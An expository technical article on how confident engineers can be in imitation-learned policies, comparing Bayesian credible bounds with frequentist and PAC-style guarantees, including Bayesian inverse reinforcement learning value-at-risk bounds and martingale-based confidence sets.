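# Can PAC-Bayes turn Bayesian confidence in imitation-learned policies into frequentist guarantees?

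## What does it mean to be confident in a learned policy?

The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) defines imitation learning as acquiring a policy by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents. A policy is a rule that maps what an agent, such as a robot or a program, observes to an action or to a distribution over actions. The person or system that supplies the examples is called the demonstrator. Engineers tend to use imitation when a task is easier to show than to specify, such as picking up a mug by its rim or crossing a cluttered room.

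Imitation learning comes in two main forms. Behaviour cloning takes a list of observations, each paired with the action the demonstrator took, and trains a model (usually a neural network) to reproduce the action from the observation. This is ordinary supervised learning, except that the policy's own actions determine what it observes next, so a small error can carry it into a situation that no demonstration covered, where it is likely to err again. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function (a score for each state of the world) under which the demonstrator's actions make sense, then computes a policy that collects as much of that reward as possible. A robot that has inferred the right goal can reach it by a path nobody demonstrated. However, infinitely many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, so the one the demonstrator had in mind can't be identified from the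 demonstrations alone.

Both forms produce a policy of unknown quality. In *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning*, Ren, Veer and Majumdar (2020) say a cloned policy may fail somewhere new because the demonstrations are unsafe or too narrow, or because the algorithm learns the wrong behavior from them. In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2017) imagine a hospital robot that learned to lift patients out of bed only by watching people do it. Before using it with patients, the hospital would want a high-confidence upper bound on how much worse the robot's policy is than the best possible one. If the bound were too high, the robot could ask for more demonstrations. It is fairly easy to compute such a bound, but hard to work out what must be true of the world for the stated confidence to be justified.

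### Cost and regret

An environment is one situation in which the policy runs. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, use the word for anything external to the robot, such as an obstacle field, a gust of wind or an object to grasp. They assume that environments come from an unknown distribution and that the engineer has a sample of independent draws from it. The cost of a run is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how badly the policy did in one environment. In the simplest case, the cost is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, so the expected cost is the policy's failure rate over the distribution of environments.

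Inverse reinforcement learning has a different yardstick. The return of a run is the sum of the rewards collected along the way, usually with later rewards discounted, and the expected return averages this over whatever is random in the world and in the policy. Regret is the gap in expected return between the best policy under the true reward and the policy in question. Brown and Niekum call the same quantity policy loss. With $R$ for the true reward and $V$ for expected return,

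$$\text{regret}(\pi) = V_R^{*} - V_R^{\pi}.$$

Someone who sees a mug fall can record a cost. Regret can't be observed directly, because it depends on a reward function that exists, if anywhere, in the demonstrator's head. Regret also has no natural unit, since doubling every reward doubles the regret but leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Brown and Niekum therefore have to fix the scale by convention before they can bound regret.

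### Two ways to be 95% sure

The Bayesian way starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the unknown quantity that expresses what the engineer believes before seeing data. Call the unknown $\theta$. It could be a failure rate or, in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, the demonstrator's whole reward function. The engineer then picks a likelihood, a model of how probable any given data $D$ would be for each value of $\theta$. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, lay out the remaining step: once the data are in, Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood and rescales the product so that it sums to one. The result is the posterior,

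$$p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta).$$

A 95% credible bound is a number $U(D)$ such that the posterior puts 95% of its mass at or below $U(D)$. The data $D$ are what the engineer saw, so both the data and the bound are fixed. The parameter $\theta$ varies in the sense that the engineer is unsure about it.

A frequentist guarantee instead treats the truth $\theta$ as one fixed number and the data as random, so the bound computed from the data is random too. The procedure guarantees that, whatever $\theta$ is, if the assumptions hold, the bound is wrong in at most 5% of repeated datasets. A bound's coverage is the share of repeated datasets in which it holds. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) presents the two definitions side by side and warns that, although they look similar, a credible interval does not in general have frequentist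 coverage.

There is still a connection, and it fits on one line:

$$\int \Pr(\theta \le U(D) \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)\, d\theta \;=\; \int \Pr(\theta \le U(D) \mid D)\, p(D)\, dD \;=\; 0.95.$$

The left side is coverage, averaged over the prior. Both integrals sum over the same joint distribution of truths and datasets, but in a different order. In the middle one, the posterior probability is 95% for every dataset because the engineer chose $U$ that way. Harris and Breheny (2025), in *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals*, prove this for credible sets in general, provided the likelihood matches the process that generates the data. So if the truth is drawn from the prior, 95% credible bounds hold 95% of the time.

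*On the Uncertainty of the Bayesian Estimator* (2016), a dialogue by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, describes a goddess who each morning draws a truth from an urn filled according to the prior, then generates data from that truth. Over many mornings, the credible sets contain the truth at their stated rate. If the truth is fixed and only the data vary, that average places no useful limit on coverage at that particular truth, and a 99% credible set could contain it only 1% of the time. Harris and Breheny give a less extreme example, with a single measurement of a quantity, noise of variance 1, and a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1. Their 80% credible interval contains the true value more than 80% of the time where the prior density is high and less often where it is low. The coverage works out to about 93% if the true value is 0 and about 43% if it is 2.

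### Twenty runs of one policy

Suppose an engineer runs a finished policy in 20 independently sampled environments and counts the failures. The policy's true failure rate is 5%, but the engineer does not know this. The engineer thinks the policy is excellent, and so uses a Beta(1, 99) prior over the failure rate, with a mean of 1% and only 0.6% of its mass above 5%.

With a Beta($a$, $b$) prior, $k$ failures in $n$ runs give the posterior Beta($a+k$, $b+n-k$). Beta(1, 99) is therefore the posterior an engineer would reach by starting from the flat prior Beta(1, 1), which treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% alike, and observing 98 runs without a failure. Those 98 hypothetical runs carry almost five times the weight of the 20 real ones.

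After 20 clean runs the posterior is Beta(1, 119), and its 95% upper bound is $1 - 0.05^{1/119}$, or 2.5%. After one failure the bound is 3.9%. Both are below the truth. It takes a second failure to lift the bound to 5.2%, and the chance of seeing two or more failures in 20 runs is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} - 20 \times 0.05 \times 0.95^{19} \approx 0.26.$$

The 95% credible bound therefore holds in about 26% of datasets.

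| Failures in 20 runs | Chance of this at a true rate of 5% | Bound from Beta(1, 99) | Bound from flat prior | Exact binomial bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 2.5% | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| 1 | 38% | 3.9% | 20.7% | 21.6% |
| 2 | 19% | 5.2% | 27.1% | 28.3% |

Bayes' rule still works correctly here, and the bound holds 95% of the time when averaged over the prior. About 91.7% of the prior's mass is on failure rates below 2.5%, where the bound always holds because it is never lower than 2.5%. Over the other 8.3%, it holds roughly 40% of the time, which brings the average to 95%. A policy that fails one time in twenty is in this second region, where the engineer had placed little weight.

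More data would help, but slowly. The usual reassurance is the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. As Haußmann and colleagues summarise it, if the likelihood is correct and some regularity conditions hold, the prior's influence fades as data accumulate, and credible and confidence intervals end up agreeing. With 200 runs instead of 20, the Beta(1, 99) bound exceeds 5% whenever the engineer sees nine or more failures. That happens in about 67% of datasets, up from 26% with 20 runs but still well below 95%.

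The last column of the table uses no prior. It gives the exact binomial bound, or Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the failure rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would have only a 5% chance. With no failures in 20 trials, solving $(1-p)^{20} = 0.05$ gives a bound of 13.9%. Software usually computes the bound as a quantile of a Beta distribution, but *RubricWorld* (2026) explains that the Beta is a computing device here, not a prior. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends the bound as a safe default for yes-or-no outcomes because its coverage is at least 95% for every sample size and every true failure rate.

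The flat prior nearly achieves this. Its bound after 20 successful runs equals the exact bound after 21, as if it had counted one imaginary success, so it is always slightly too low. If the true failure rate were just above 13.3%, 5.8% of datasets would contain no failures, and the flat-prior bound would be wrong in all of them, exceeding the 5% error rate it is supposed to allow. At the true rate of 5%, both bounds hold in every dataset because neither can fall below 13%. But this also makes them loose. After 20 flawless runs, we can conclude only that the policy succeeds at least about 86% of the time. The confident prior gave the engineer a bound more than five times tighter, but with lower coverage.

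Robotics researchers use both kinds of bound. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) reports success rates as posteriors under the flat prior, while *CORE-RL* (2026) accepts a policy for deployment only if the exact upper bound on its failure probability is below a set threshold. With a flat prior and a reasonable number of runs, the choice makes little practical difference. It matters when the prior supplies most of the information, as is likely when a reward function is inferred from a handful of demonstrations.

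### Is the average good enough?

Not every statistician would worry about the 26%. Bayarri and Berger (2004) argue in *The Interplay of Bayesian and Frequentist Analysis* that textbook frequentism concerns imaginary repetitions of the same problem with the same truth, whereas in practice people apply a method to a long series of different problems and should care how often it is right across the series. Their example is a 95% interval for a success rate, based on 50 trials and adapted from a standard uninformative prior. Its coverage drops to 88.4% when the true rate is 4.9% but stays close to 95% when averaged over nearby rates, and they think a practical person should be content with that.

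This is a fair point about a mild prior, but it is much weaker for Beta(1, 99). A manufacturer that certified hundreds of policies with that prior would get the advertised 95% only if the real failure rates were spread the way the prior is, with 95% of them under 3%. Whether they are is a fact about the manufacturer's policies that can't be derived from Bayes' rule. Bayarri and Berger would presumably agree, since they write that if a Bayesian's 90% intervals contained the unknowns only about 70% of the time, something would be seriously wrong.

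Wasserman (2006), in *Frequentist Bayes is Objective*, illustrates the worry with a short play. A ruined physicist tracks down his old statistical consultant after later measurements show that only 3% of thousands of 95% intervals contained the true value. The consultant is unmoved, because he had "guaranteed coherence not coverage". According to Shalizi, something like this had happened in a project Wasserman worked on. Wasserman treats coverage as necessary but not sufficient. A procedure that always reports "the failure rate is at most 100%" has perfect coverage and is useless. Requiring coverage as a minimum seems right for a hospital about to let one particular robot lift patients. If that robot's failure rate is higher than its designers supposed, good performance averaged over other robots that might have existed is little comfort.

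### What a bound has to assume

Bounds on learned policies differ mainly in how much they take for granted, and three sets of assumptions cover most of them.

The strongest set of assumptions is that the prior and the likelihood are both correct. The one-line identity then applies, so a credible bound holds at its stated rate, averaged over truths drawn from the prior.

A weaker set of assumptions keeps the likelihood but allows the prior to be wrong, provided it gives the truth some weight. The bound must then hold for each fixed truth, and it will generally be looser because the prior may favour the wrong answers. In the example of the 20 runs, the likelihood is easy to justify. If runs are independent and each one either succeeds or fails, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution regardless of how the policy works internally. The likelihood is harder to justify when learning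 a reward, because it is a formula for how a person chooses actions, and people may not follow it.

It is also possible to require neither, if the engineer can observe the policy's cost on environments sampled independently from the distribution it will later face. The exact binomial bound already works this way for one policy fixed in advance. PAC-Bayes bounds do something similar for a learner that uses the data to choose a distribution over policies, and their "prior" need not express anyone's beliefs. These are still assumptions, and they are awkward for imitation because a demonstration records what the demonstrator did and doesn't include the cost that the learned policy would have incurred in the same environment.

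## How do Bayesian methods bound the loss of an imitated policy?

Regret depends on an unobserved reward function, so a Bayesian bound has to start by estimating that function. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) proposed using demonstrations to infer a probability distribution over reward functions. Each reward function implies a regret for a given policy, so this distribution also gives a distribution over regrets, from which Brown and Niekum derive their upper bound.

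### From demonstrations to a posterior over rewards

The learner is given every part of the task except the reward: the states, the actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the discount $\gamma$ that shrinks later rewards. Brown and Niekum assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ lists $k$ known properties of a state, such as the type of terrain, and $w$ gives how much the demonstrator likes or dislikes each one. Learning the reward then means learning the $k$ weights in $w$, which they scale so that the absolute values sum to 1.

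Ramachandran and Amir assume that the demonstrator is trying to maximise total reward, rather than exploring, and follows one fixed policy throughout. Each action then counts as a separate piece of evidence. They model the choice of action with a softmax, a formula that turns scores into probabilities:

$$P(a \mid s, R) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q_R^*(s,a)\big).$$

$Q_R^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. The action probabilities in each state sum to 1, and the likelihood of the demonstrations is the product of the probabilities of all the recorded actions. The rationality parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably the demonstrator picks high-value actions. At $\beta = 0$ the demonstrator acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows its choices approach optimal ones.

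Suppose the demonstrator comes to a junction, and the learner assigns equal prior probability to two reward functions. Going left is better by 0.1 under the first, and going right is better by 0.1 under the second. The demonstrator goes left. With $\beta = 10$, the softmax gives this action a probability of 73% under the first reward and 27% under the second, so those are also the posterior probabilities of the two rewards. Two more left turns would raise the first reward's posterior probability to 95%. With $\beta = 50$, a single left turn would raise it to 99.3%.

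The prior can encode knowledge about the task. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for someone who knows nothing about the rewards, a Gaussian or Laplace prior if most states probably have negligible reward, and a Beta-shaped prior if a few goal states have high reward and the rest have little. Brown and Niekum use the uniform prior and leave the others to future work.

The posterior has no simple formula because the optimal values change with the reward in a complicated way. Ramachandran and Amir sample from it with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that spends time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Each step proposes a reward close to the current one and compares their posterior densities. The walk always moves if the new reward is more probable, and otherwise moves with probability equal to the new density divided by the current one. Each proposal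 requires solving a planning problem, which takes a lot of computation. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, reduces this work by starting from the best policy for the previous reward, which usually needs only a few changes.

Ramachandran and Amir prove that, with a uniform prior, the number of steps the walk needs grows roughly with the square of the number of states, provided that the largest possible reward shrinks as the number of states rises. They argue that this condition is not restrictive because rewards can be rescaled. But if $\beta$ stays fixed, smaller rewards describe a less reliable demonstrator, and if $\beta$ rises to compensate, their bound on the number of steps becomes exponential in the number of states. Brown and Niekum run the walk for 10,000 steps.

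### From the posterior to a bound

The next step works for any policy, even one not learned from the demonstrations. For each sampled reward, the algorithm computes the regret the policy would have if that reward were the true one, then sorts the regrets from smallest to largest. Brown and Niekum want the value at risk, a term from finance for a high quantile of a loss. Under the posterior, there is a 95% chance that the policy's regret does not exceed the 0.95 value at risk, so this value is a 95% credible bound.

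With finitely many samples, the observed quantile could be too low by chance. Brown and Niekum therefore go a little further up the sorted list. For $N$ samples, quantile level $\alpha$ and 95% confidence, they take the value at position

$$j = \left\lceil N\alpha + 1.645\sqrt{N\alpha(1-\alpha)} - \tfrac{1}{2} \right\rceil.$$

Discarding the first 100 steps of the walk and keeping every 20th after that leaves about 495 samples. The plain 0.95 quantile would be the 471st value, but the formula gives the 478th.

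This uses 95% in two ways. The quantile level $\alpha$ is the share of the posterior that should lie below the bound. The 95% confidence applies to the sampler's random walk. If the engineer reran the sampler many times on the same demonstrations, the reported value would be at or above the true posterior quantile in about 95% of runs. With 100 times as many samples, the formula would pick position 47,105 out of 49,500, almost exactly the 0.95 quantile. The allowance for sampling error would nearly disappear, but the engineer would have learned nothing more about the demonstrator.

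The confidence level gives no protection if the demonstrations happen to be misleading. Drawing more samples would only estimate the wrong quantile more precisely. Protection has to come from the posterior, whose 95% is correct on average over the prior if the prior and likelihood are both right. Even as a measure of sampling error, the confidence level is approximate, because the formula treats successive samples as independent. Brown and Niekum also remove repeated state-action pairs from the demonstrations because frequent pairs were having too much influence, so the posterior they sample from isn't quite the one the softmax defines.

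### Bounds without a prior

Older bounds avoid the posterior altogether. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the fact that a linear reward makes a policy's expected return linear too:

$$V_R^{\pi} = w \cdot \mu(\pi), \qquad \mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \,\Big|\, \pi\Big].$$

The vector $\mu(\pi)$ holds the policy's feature expectations, the discounted total of each feature it is expected to encounter. If the learner's feature expectations are within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's in Euclidean distance, its return is within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's for every allowed choice of $w$, so the learner can match the demonstrator without knowing the demonstrator's reward.

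The learner still has to estimate the demonstrator's feature expectations from $m$ recorded trajectories. If each feature lies between 0 and 1, its discounted total lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded quantities strays from its mean, then says that one estimate is off by more than $t$ with probability at most $2e^{-2mt^2(1-\gamma)^2}$. Adding up this probability over $k$ features and setting $t = \varepsilon/(2\sqrt{k})$ gives Abbeel and Ng's sample size for a guarantee that fails with probability at most $\delta$:

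$$m \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) treats the problem as a game in which the learner picks a policy and an opponent picks the reward weights that make it perform worst relative to the demonstrator. If the learner knows which features are good and which are bad, its policy can be better than the demonstrator's. When planning is exact and the features can express the reward, the paper's formula for the number of demonstrations has 18 where Abbeel and Ng's has $2k$, with $k$ the number of features, so it requires fewer demonstrations only when there are more than nine features.

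Both guarantees are frequentist. They hold for any fixed reward within the linear model, with the stated probability over the demonstrations, and they need neither a prior nor a softmax. However, they compare the learner with the demonstrator, who may be far from optimal, so reading them as regret bounds requires assuming that the demonstrator is optimal.

### Two hundred random worlds

Brown and Niekum tested their bound on 200 random 9-by-9 grids. Each cell had one of eight terrain types, and a move went in the intended direction 70% of the time and sideways otherwise. For each grid, they drew random reward weights and generated 100-step demonstrations from the optimal policy. They then bounded the regret of a policy learned with Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

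| Demonstrations | 0.95 value at risk | 0.99 value at risk | Hoeffding-style bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9372 | 1.1428 | 142.59 |
| 5 | 0.2532 | 0.2937 | 63.77 |
| 9 | 0.1328 | 0.1535 | 47.53 |

The 0.95 bound was at or above the true regret in 98% of trials, averaged over the different numbers of demonstrations, and the 0.99 bound held in every trial. Brown and Niekum calculate that Syed and Schapire's formula would require 23,146 demonstrations to guarantee the bound of 0.9372 that their own method reached with one. The formula as Brown and Niekum print it gives about 11,800 with eight features, a discount of 0.9 and 95% confidence, which is still far too many to demonstrate by hand.

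The Hoeffding-style bounds in the table are vacuous because they exceed the largest regret any policy could have. The rewards of two cells in these worlds can differ by at most 1, so with a discount of 0.9 regret cannot exceed 10, but the bound after nine demonstrations is 47.53.

The comparison favours the Bayesian bound, though, because Brown and Niekum drew the true weights from the same set of normalised weight vectors over which their prior was uniform. Their demonstrator was optimal and they set $\beta$ to 100, so the likelihood was nearly right as well. Under those conditions, a correct 95% credible bound should hold in about 95% of trials, because the test averages over the prior. A result of 98% shows that the sampler and the code work, but not how often the bound would hold for a particular nurse whose priorities are unusual under the prior. The Hoeffding-style bound would hold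 at its stated rate for that nurse too, if the features could express the nurse's reward, and this guarantee accounts for much of its looseness.

A further experiment shows that the bounds' average accuracy can fall even when the prior matches the true rewards. Brown and Niekum took the optimal policy for the true reward, changed its action in up to 64 of the 81 cells, and bounded the regret of the changed policy. After one demonstration, the 0.90 and 0.95 bounds became less accurate as the number of changes rose. The policy depended on the true reward in a way that the demonstrations didn't reveal, so the posterior no longer described what was known about the policy's regret. After nine demonstrations, accuracy stayed above 95% even for policies that were wrong in more than three-quarters of the cells.

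In a driving simulator, they used the bound to rank three policies after a single demonstration of safe driving. The average bounds over 20 repetitions were 0.85 for a policy that avoided collisions, 1.09 for one that ignored other cars and 2.44 for one that tried to hit them. A worst-case bound based on feature expectations ranked the safe policy last. It penalised that policy for favouring the right lane, because the demonstrator had used all the lanes and collisions took up relatively little driving time. The posterior was based on the demonstrator's individual choices, which indicated that collisions were bad. Such a ranking can be useful even to someone who doesn't trust the exact percentages.

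### Trusting the demonstrator too much

In the next test, the demonstrators took a random action 20% of the time. With $\beta$ above 1 and up to 10, the bounds were highly accurate and still tighter than the worst-case bound. With $\beta = 50$, the bounds were often below the true regret. Brown and Niekum cite earlier work that used values between 25 and 500 for expert demonstrations, so 50 was not an extreme setting.

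Suppose that in the junction example, right is the better turn but the demonstrator goes left by mistake. With $\beta = 50$, the learner is 99.3% sure that left is better, so the 0.95 value at risk of a policy that turns left is zero, although its true regret is 0.1. With $\beta = 10$, the learner still assigns 27% probability to the correct reward, and the bound is 0.1, which matches the true regret. The failure at $\beta = 50$ is not due to sampling error. Brown and Niekum leave the tuning of $\beta$ for a particular demonstrator to future work, so the engineer has to choose the value of $\beta$, which determines whether the bound holds.

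### When has the robot seen enough?

Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the bound into a rule for when to stop asking for demonstrations. They first divide regret by the regret of a policy that acts at random:

$$\text{normalised regret} = \frac{V_R^{*} - V_R^{\pi}}{V_R^{*} - V_R^{\text{random}}}.$$

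A value of 0 means optimal and 1 means no better than random, so a user can set a threshold of, say, 0.3 without knowing the units of the reward. After each demonstration, the robot updates its posterior and recomputes the upper limit on the 0.95 value at risk. It stops when the limit falls to the user's threshold.

Checking after every demonstration is harmless if the prior and likelihood are correct, because the posterior doesn't depend on why data collection stopped. It is riskier for one fixed demonstrator, because each check is another chance to stop on an unrepresentative run of demonstrations.

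In simulated grid and driving tasks with optimal demonstrations, the rule nearly always identified correctly whether the policy met the threshold. It needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than a rule that held some back to test the policy's predictions. Stopping once the policy had stayed the same for several demonstrations required even fewer in these tasks, but was much less accurate. Letting the robot choose where to get a demonstration reduced the number needed by about another 13%. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) introduced that idea, with the robot asking about the state with the highest value at risk.

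Trinh and colleagues also list how many demonstrations the Hoeffding bounds would require. For a threshold of 0.1, Abbeel and Ng's formula gives 1,624,056 and Syed and Schapire's gives 3,654,126. For 0.5, the numbers fall to 64,963 and 146,166. The calculations use four features and a discount of 0.95, but they enter the normalised threshold as if it were raw regret. If a random policy had a raw regret of 5, the value entered for a threshold of 0.1 should have been 0.5, which would reduce the required number 25-fold. Abbeel and Ng's formula would still require about 65,000 demonstrations, each a full trajectory, whereas a demonstration in the grid and driving tasks was a single action in a single state.

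To test how well the rule tolerates mistakes, they replaced a growing share of the demonstrations with suboptimal ones. The stopping decisions stayed above 95% accuracy until around 30% of demonstrations were suboptimal, which they take as evidence of decent robustness. The false positive rate, which covers cases where the rule ends the demonstrations while the robot's regret is still above the threshold, matters more for safety. It stayed below 5% until around 20% of demonstrations were suboptimal, and it rose faster than overall accuracy fell.

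Eleven people then taught the simulated robot in a grid task and a driving task, without knowing which stopping rule was in use. About 14% of their grid demonstrations and 8% of their driving demonstrations were suboptimal. The value-at-risk rule needed demonstrations in 22% of the states in the grid task and 25% in the driving task, significantly fewer than either alternative. Participants also rated how well the final policy matched what they intended, on a scale from 1 to 5. The value-at-risk rule averaged 4.31 for the grid and 4.15 for driving, compared with 4.00 in both tasks for the rule based on held-back demonstrations and 3.47 and 3.00 for the unchanged-policy rule, but these differences were not statistically significant. The study does not report how often the bound held, although this was measurable because every participant worked from a reward function with explicit weights.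 It would have been a rare test of coverage with human demonstrators.

### Newer Bayesian bounds

Work since 2025 keeps the same basic structure. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) look for a policy whose regret is below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. PAC ("probably approximately correct") usually describes a frequentist guarantee, but here the probability is over the reward posterior. They also assume a softmax demonstrator with a known $\beta$. Their advance is to request the demonstration expected to reveal most about where the current policy is making a serious mistake.

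They point out that the state with the highest value at risk can be a poor place for a demonstration. Suppose a robot faces a choice worth plus or minus 2 in one state, then a choice worth plus or minus 10 in the next, and doesn't know which action is good in either. With a discount of 0.9, the first state has the higher value at risk because it includes the possible loss at the second. If the robot is equally likely to start in either state, a demonstration at the first lowers expected regret from 10.5 to 9.5, while one at the second lowers it to 1. Even so, the value-at-risk rule roughly matched the new method on one of their two sets of random grids.

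The expected number of requests before the posterior meets the target has a proven upper bound. For a 100-state grid with four actions, $\beta = 4$, a discount of 0.9, and $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 0.1, the bound is about 1.5 trillion. In the paper's experiments on grids of that size, a version of the method that gives more weight to frequently visited states met the target after about 50 requests. The theorem shows that the process ends, but its bound is too loose to help plan how many demonstrations to collect.

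The posterior can also be computed inaccurately. Markov chain sampling becomes too slow for large problems, so researchers turn to variational inference, which adjusts the parameters of a simple family of distributions until it resembles the posterior. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods on 100 random grids with a known prior and a correctly specified softmax demonstrator. The 90% credible intervals for a state's reward contained the true value 88.8% of the time with a Markov chain sampler, 90.1% with the paper's own variational method, and 52.1% with an earlier variational method called AVRIL. Because the prior and likelihood were correct, AVRIL's low coverage came from its approximation, which ties rewards to a single estimate of the optimal values and so loses much of the uncertainty.

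The new method also learns from raw pixels, and on the Atari game Pong it scored 19.7, against 20.0 for a strong imitation method with no posterior. On the grids, it was weakest in the tail of the posterior. Bajgar and colleagues used each method to optimise a policy for the worst 10% of cases under that method's own posterior, then scored the policies on the worst 10% under the more exact posterior from the Markov chain sampler. On a scale where a random policy gets 0 and an optimal one 100 under the true reward, the new method's policy scored 49.7 and the sampler's scored 62.1. They suggest that the approximation is less accurate in the tail than near the mean. That matters for a value-at-risk bound, which is taken from the tail.

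## When does a Bayesian bound hold for the true demonstrator?

A value-at-risk bound holds at its stated rate only on average over the prior, which is little help to a hospital that wants to imitate one particular nurse. The same posterior can give a guarantee for that nurse if the likelihood is correct and the prior gives the nurse's true reward nonzero weight. The engineer gets this guarantee by ruling out the hypotheses that have lost nearly all their prior weight, rather than by finding where 95% of the posterior lies.

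### How far can the truth fall?

Let $p_0(\theta)$ be the prior weight of a hypothesis, such as one reward function, and $p_t(\theta)$ its posterior weight after $t$ observations. The likelihood $L_t(\theta)$ is the probability of everything observed so far if $\theta$ is true. For the true hypothesis $\theta^*$, Bayes' rule gives

$$R_t = \frac{p_0(\theta^*)}{p_t(\theta^*)} = \sum_\theta p_0(\theta)\,\frac{L_t(\theta)}{L_t(\theta^*)}.$$

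This ratio starts at 1 and rises when the truth loses weight. A new observation $x$ multiplies the term for $\theta$ by $P_\theta(x)/P_{\theta^*}(x)$. Since $x$ comes from the true hypothesis, the average of that factor is

$$\sum_x P_{\theta^*}(x)\,\frac{P_\theta(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(x)} = \sum_x P_\theta(x) = 1.$$

So the expected next value of $R_t$ is always its current value. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale, and the standard picture is a gambler's wealth in a fair game. (If a wrong hypothesis allows outcomes that are impossible under the truth, the average falls below 1, which only helps.)

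Suppose a gambler starts with 1, can't go into debt, and stops on reaching 100. The game is fair, so the gambler's expected wealth never exceeds 1. If the chance of reaching 100 is $q$, the expected wealth is at least $100q$, so $q$ is at most 1%. This is Ville's inequality. With $1/\delta$ in place of 100, it says that

$$\Pr\big(p_t(\theta^*) > \delta\, p_0(\theta^*)\ \text{for every } t\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

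The probability here is over data from one fixed true demonstrator, and the prior doesn't have to match any real distribution of demonstrators. If the prior gives the true demonstrator a weight of one in a million and $\delta$ is 1%, then with probability at least 99%, its posterior weight stays above one in 100 million forever.

The bound is close to the best possible. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) give an example with two hypotheses. The wrong one makes the first observation certain, while the true one gives it a probability of $\delta$. If that observation occurs, which happens with probability $\delta$, the posterior weight of the true hypothesis falls to roughly $\delta$ times its prior weight. It stays there because the two hypotheses agree about everything afterwards.

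The argument does not assume independence, so the probability of the next action may depend on the whole history. A robot may also choose which state to ask about next, as long as it chooses before seeing the answer.

### Turning a posterior into a confidence set

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, use this to build a frequentist guarantee from a Bayesian prior and posterior. At each step they keep every hypothesis whose posterior weight is more than $\delta$ times its prior weight. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true hypothesis is in the set at every step. The guarantee therefore still holds if the engineer checks after each demonstration and stops whenever the result looks good. Trinh and colleagues' stopping rule was weak on this point for a fixed demonstrator. In one of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's examples, with an urn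 of 650 green and 350 red balls, the 95% ranges for the two colours no longer overlapped after 61 draws.

By Bayes' rule, a hypothesis stays in the set if

$$L_t(\theta) > \delta \sum_{\theta'} p_0(\theta')\,L_t(\theta').$$

A hypothesis is in the set only if its likelihood is at least $\delta$ times the prior-weighted average likelihood of all the hypotheses. A prior that predicted the data well raises that average and so shrinks the set. With a continuous prior, the sum becomes an integral and the weights become densities.

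The earlier example of 20 runs, with its overconfident Beta(1, 99) prior, shows what the prior is now worth. Here are the upper ends of the 95% confidence sets from that prior and from a flat one, next to the earlier bounds:

| Failures in 20 runs | Credible bound, Beta(1, 99) | Confidence set, Beta(1, 99) | Confidence set, flat prior | Exact binomial bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 14.7% | 26.1% | 13.9% |
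| 1 | 3.9% | 29.9% | 34.2% | 21.6% |
| 2 | 5.2% | 43.8% | 41.0% | 28.3% |

Both confidence sets have at least 95% coverage at every true failure rate. The confident prior still lowers the bound from 26.1% to 14.7% when the policy performs well, and raises it slightly after two failures. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas also find in their experiments that a badly wrong prior widens the set but leaves it valid. The exact binomial bound is tighter in every row because it has to hold at only one number of runs, which the engineer fixed in advance. The confidence sets also remain valid if the engineer stops at run 7 or run 300.

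*Uncertainty quantification using martingales for misspecified Gaussian processes* (2020) makes a similar comparison for a whole unknown function. Neiswanger and Ramdas drew the function from one prior and analysed noisy measurements of it with another. After three measurements, the Bayesian band was narrow and wrong, and it was still wrong after 60. The confidence band was very wide at first, then narrowed around the true function. If the prior had been right, the Bayesian band would have been the better choice because it is narrower. They assume that the noise model is correct, and say that inference is essentially impossible if the prior and likelihood are both arbitrarily wrong.

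### The worst regret in the set

For an imitated policy, the hypotheses are reward functions. The engineer computes the policy's regret under each reward in the confidence set and reports the largest:

$$U_t(\pi) = \max_{R \in C_t} \big(V_R^{*} - V_R^{\pi}\big).$$

If the true reward is in $C_t$, the true regret is at most $U_t(\pi)$ for every policy $\pi$ at once, including one the learner picked after seeing the demonstrations.

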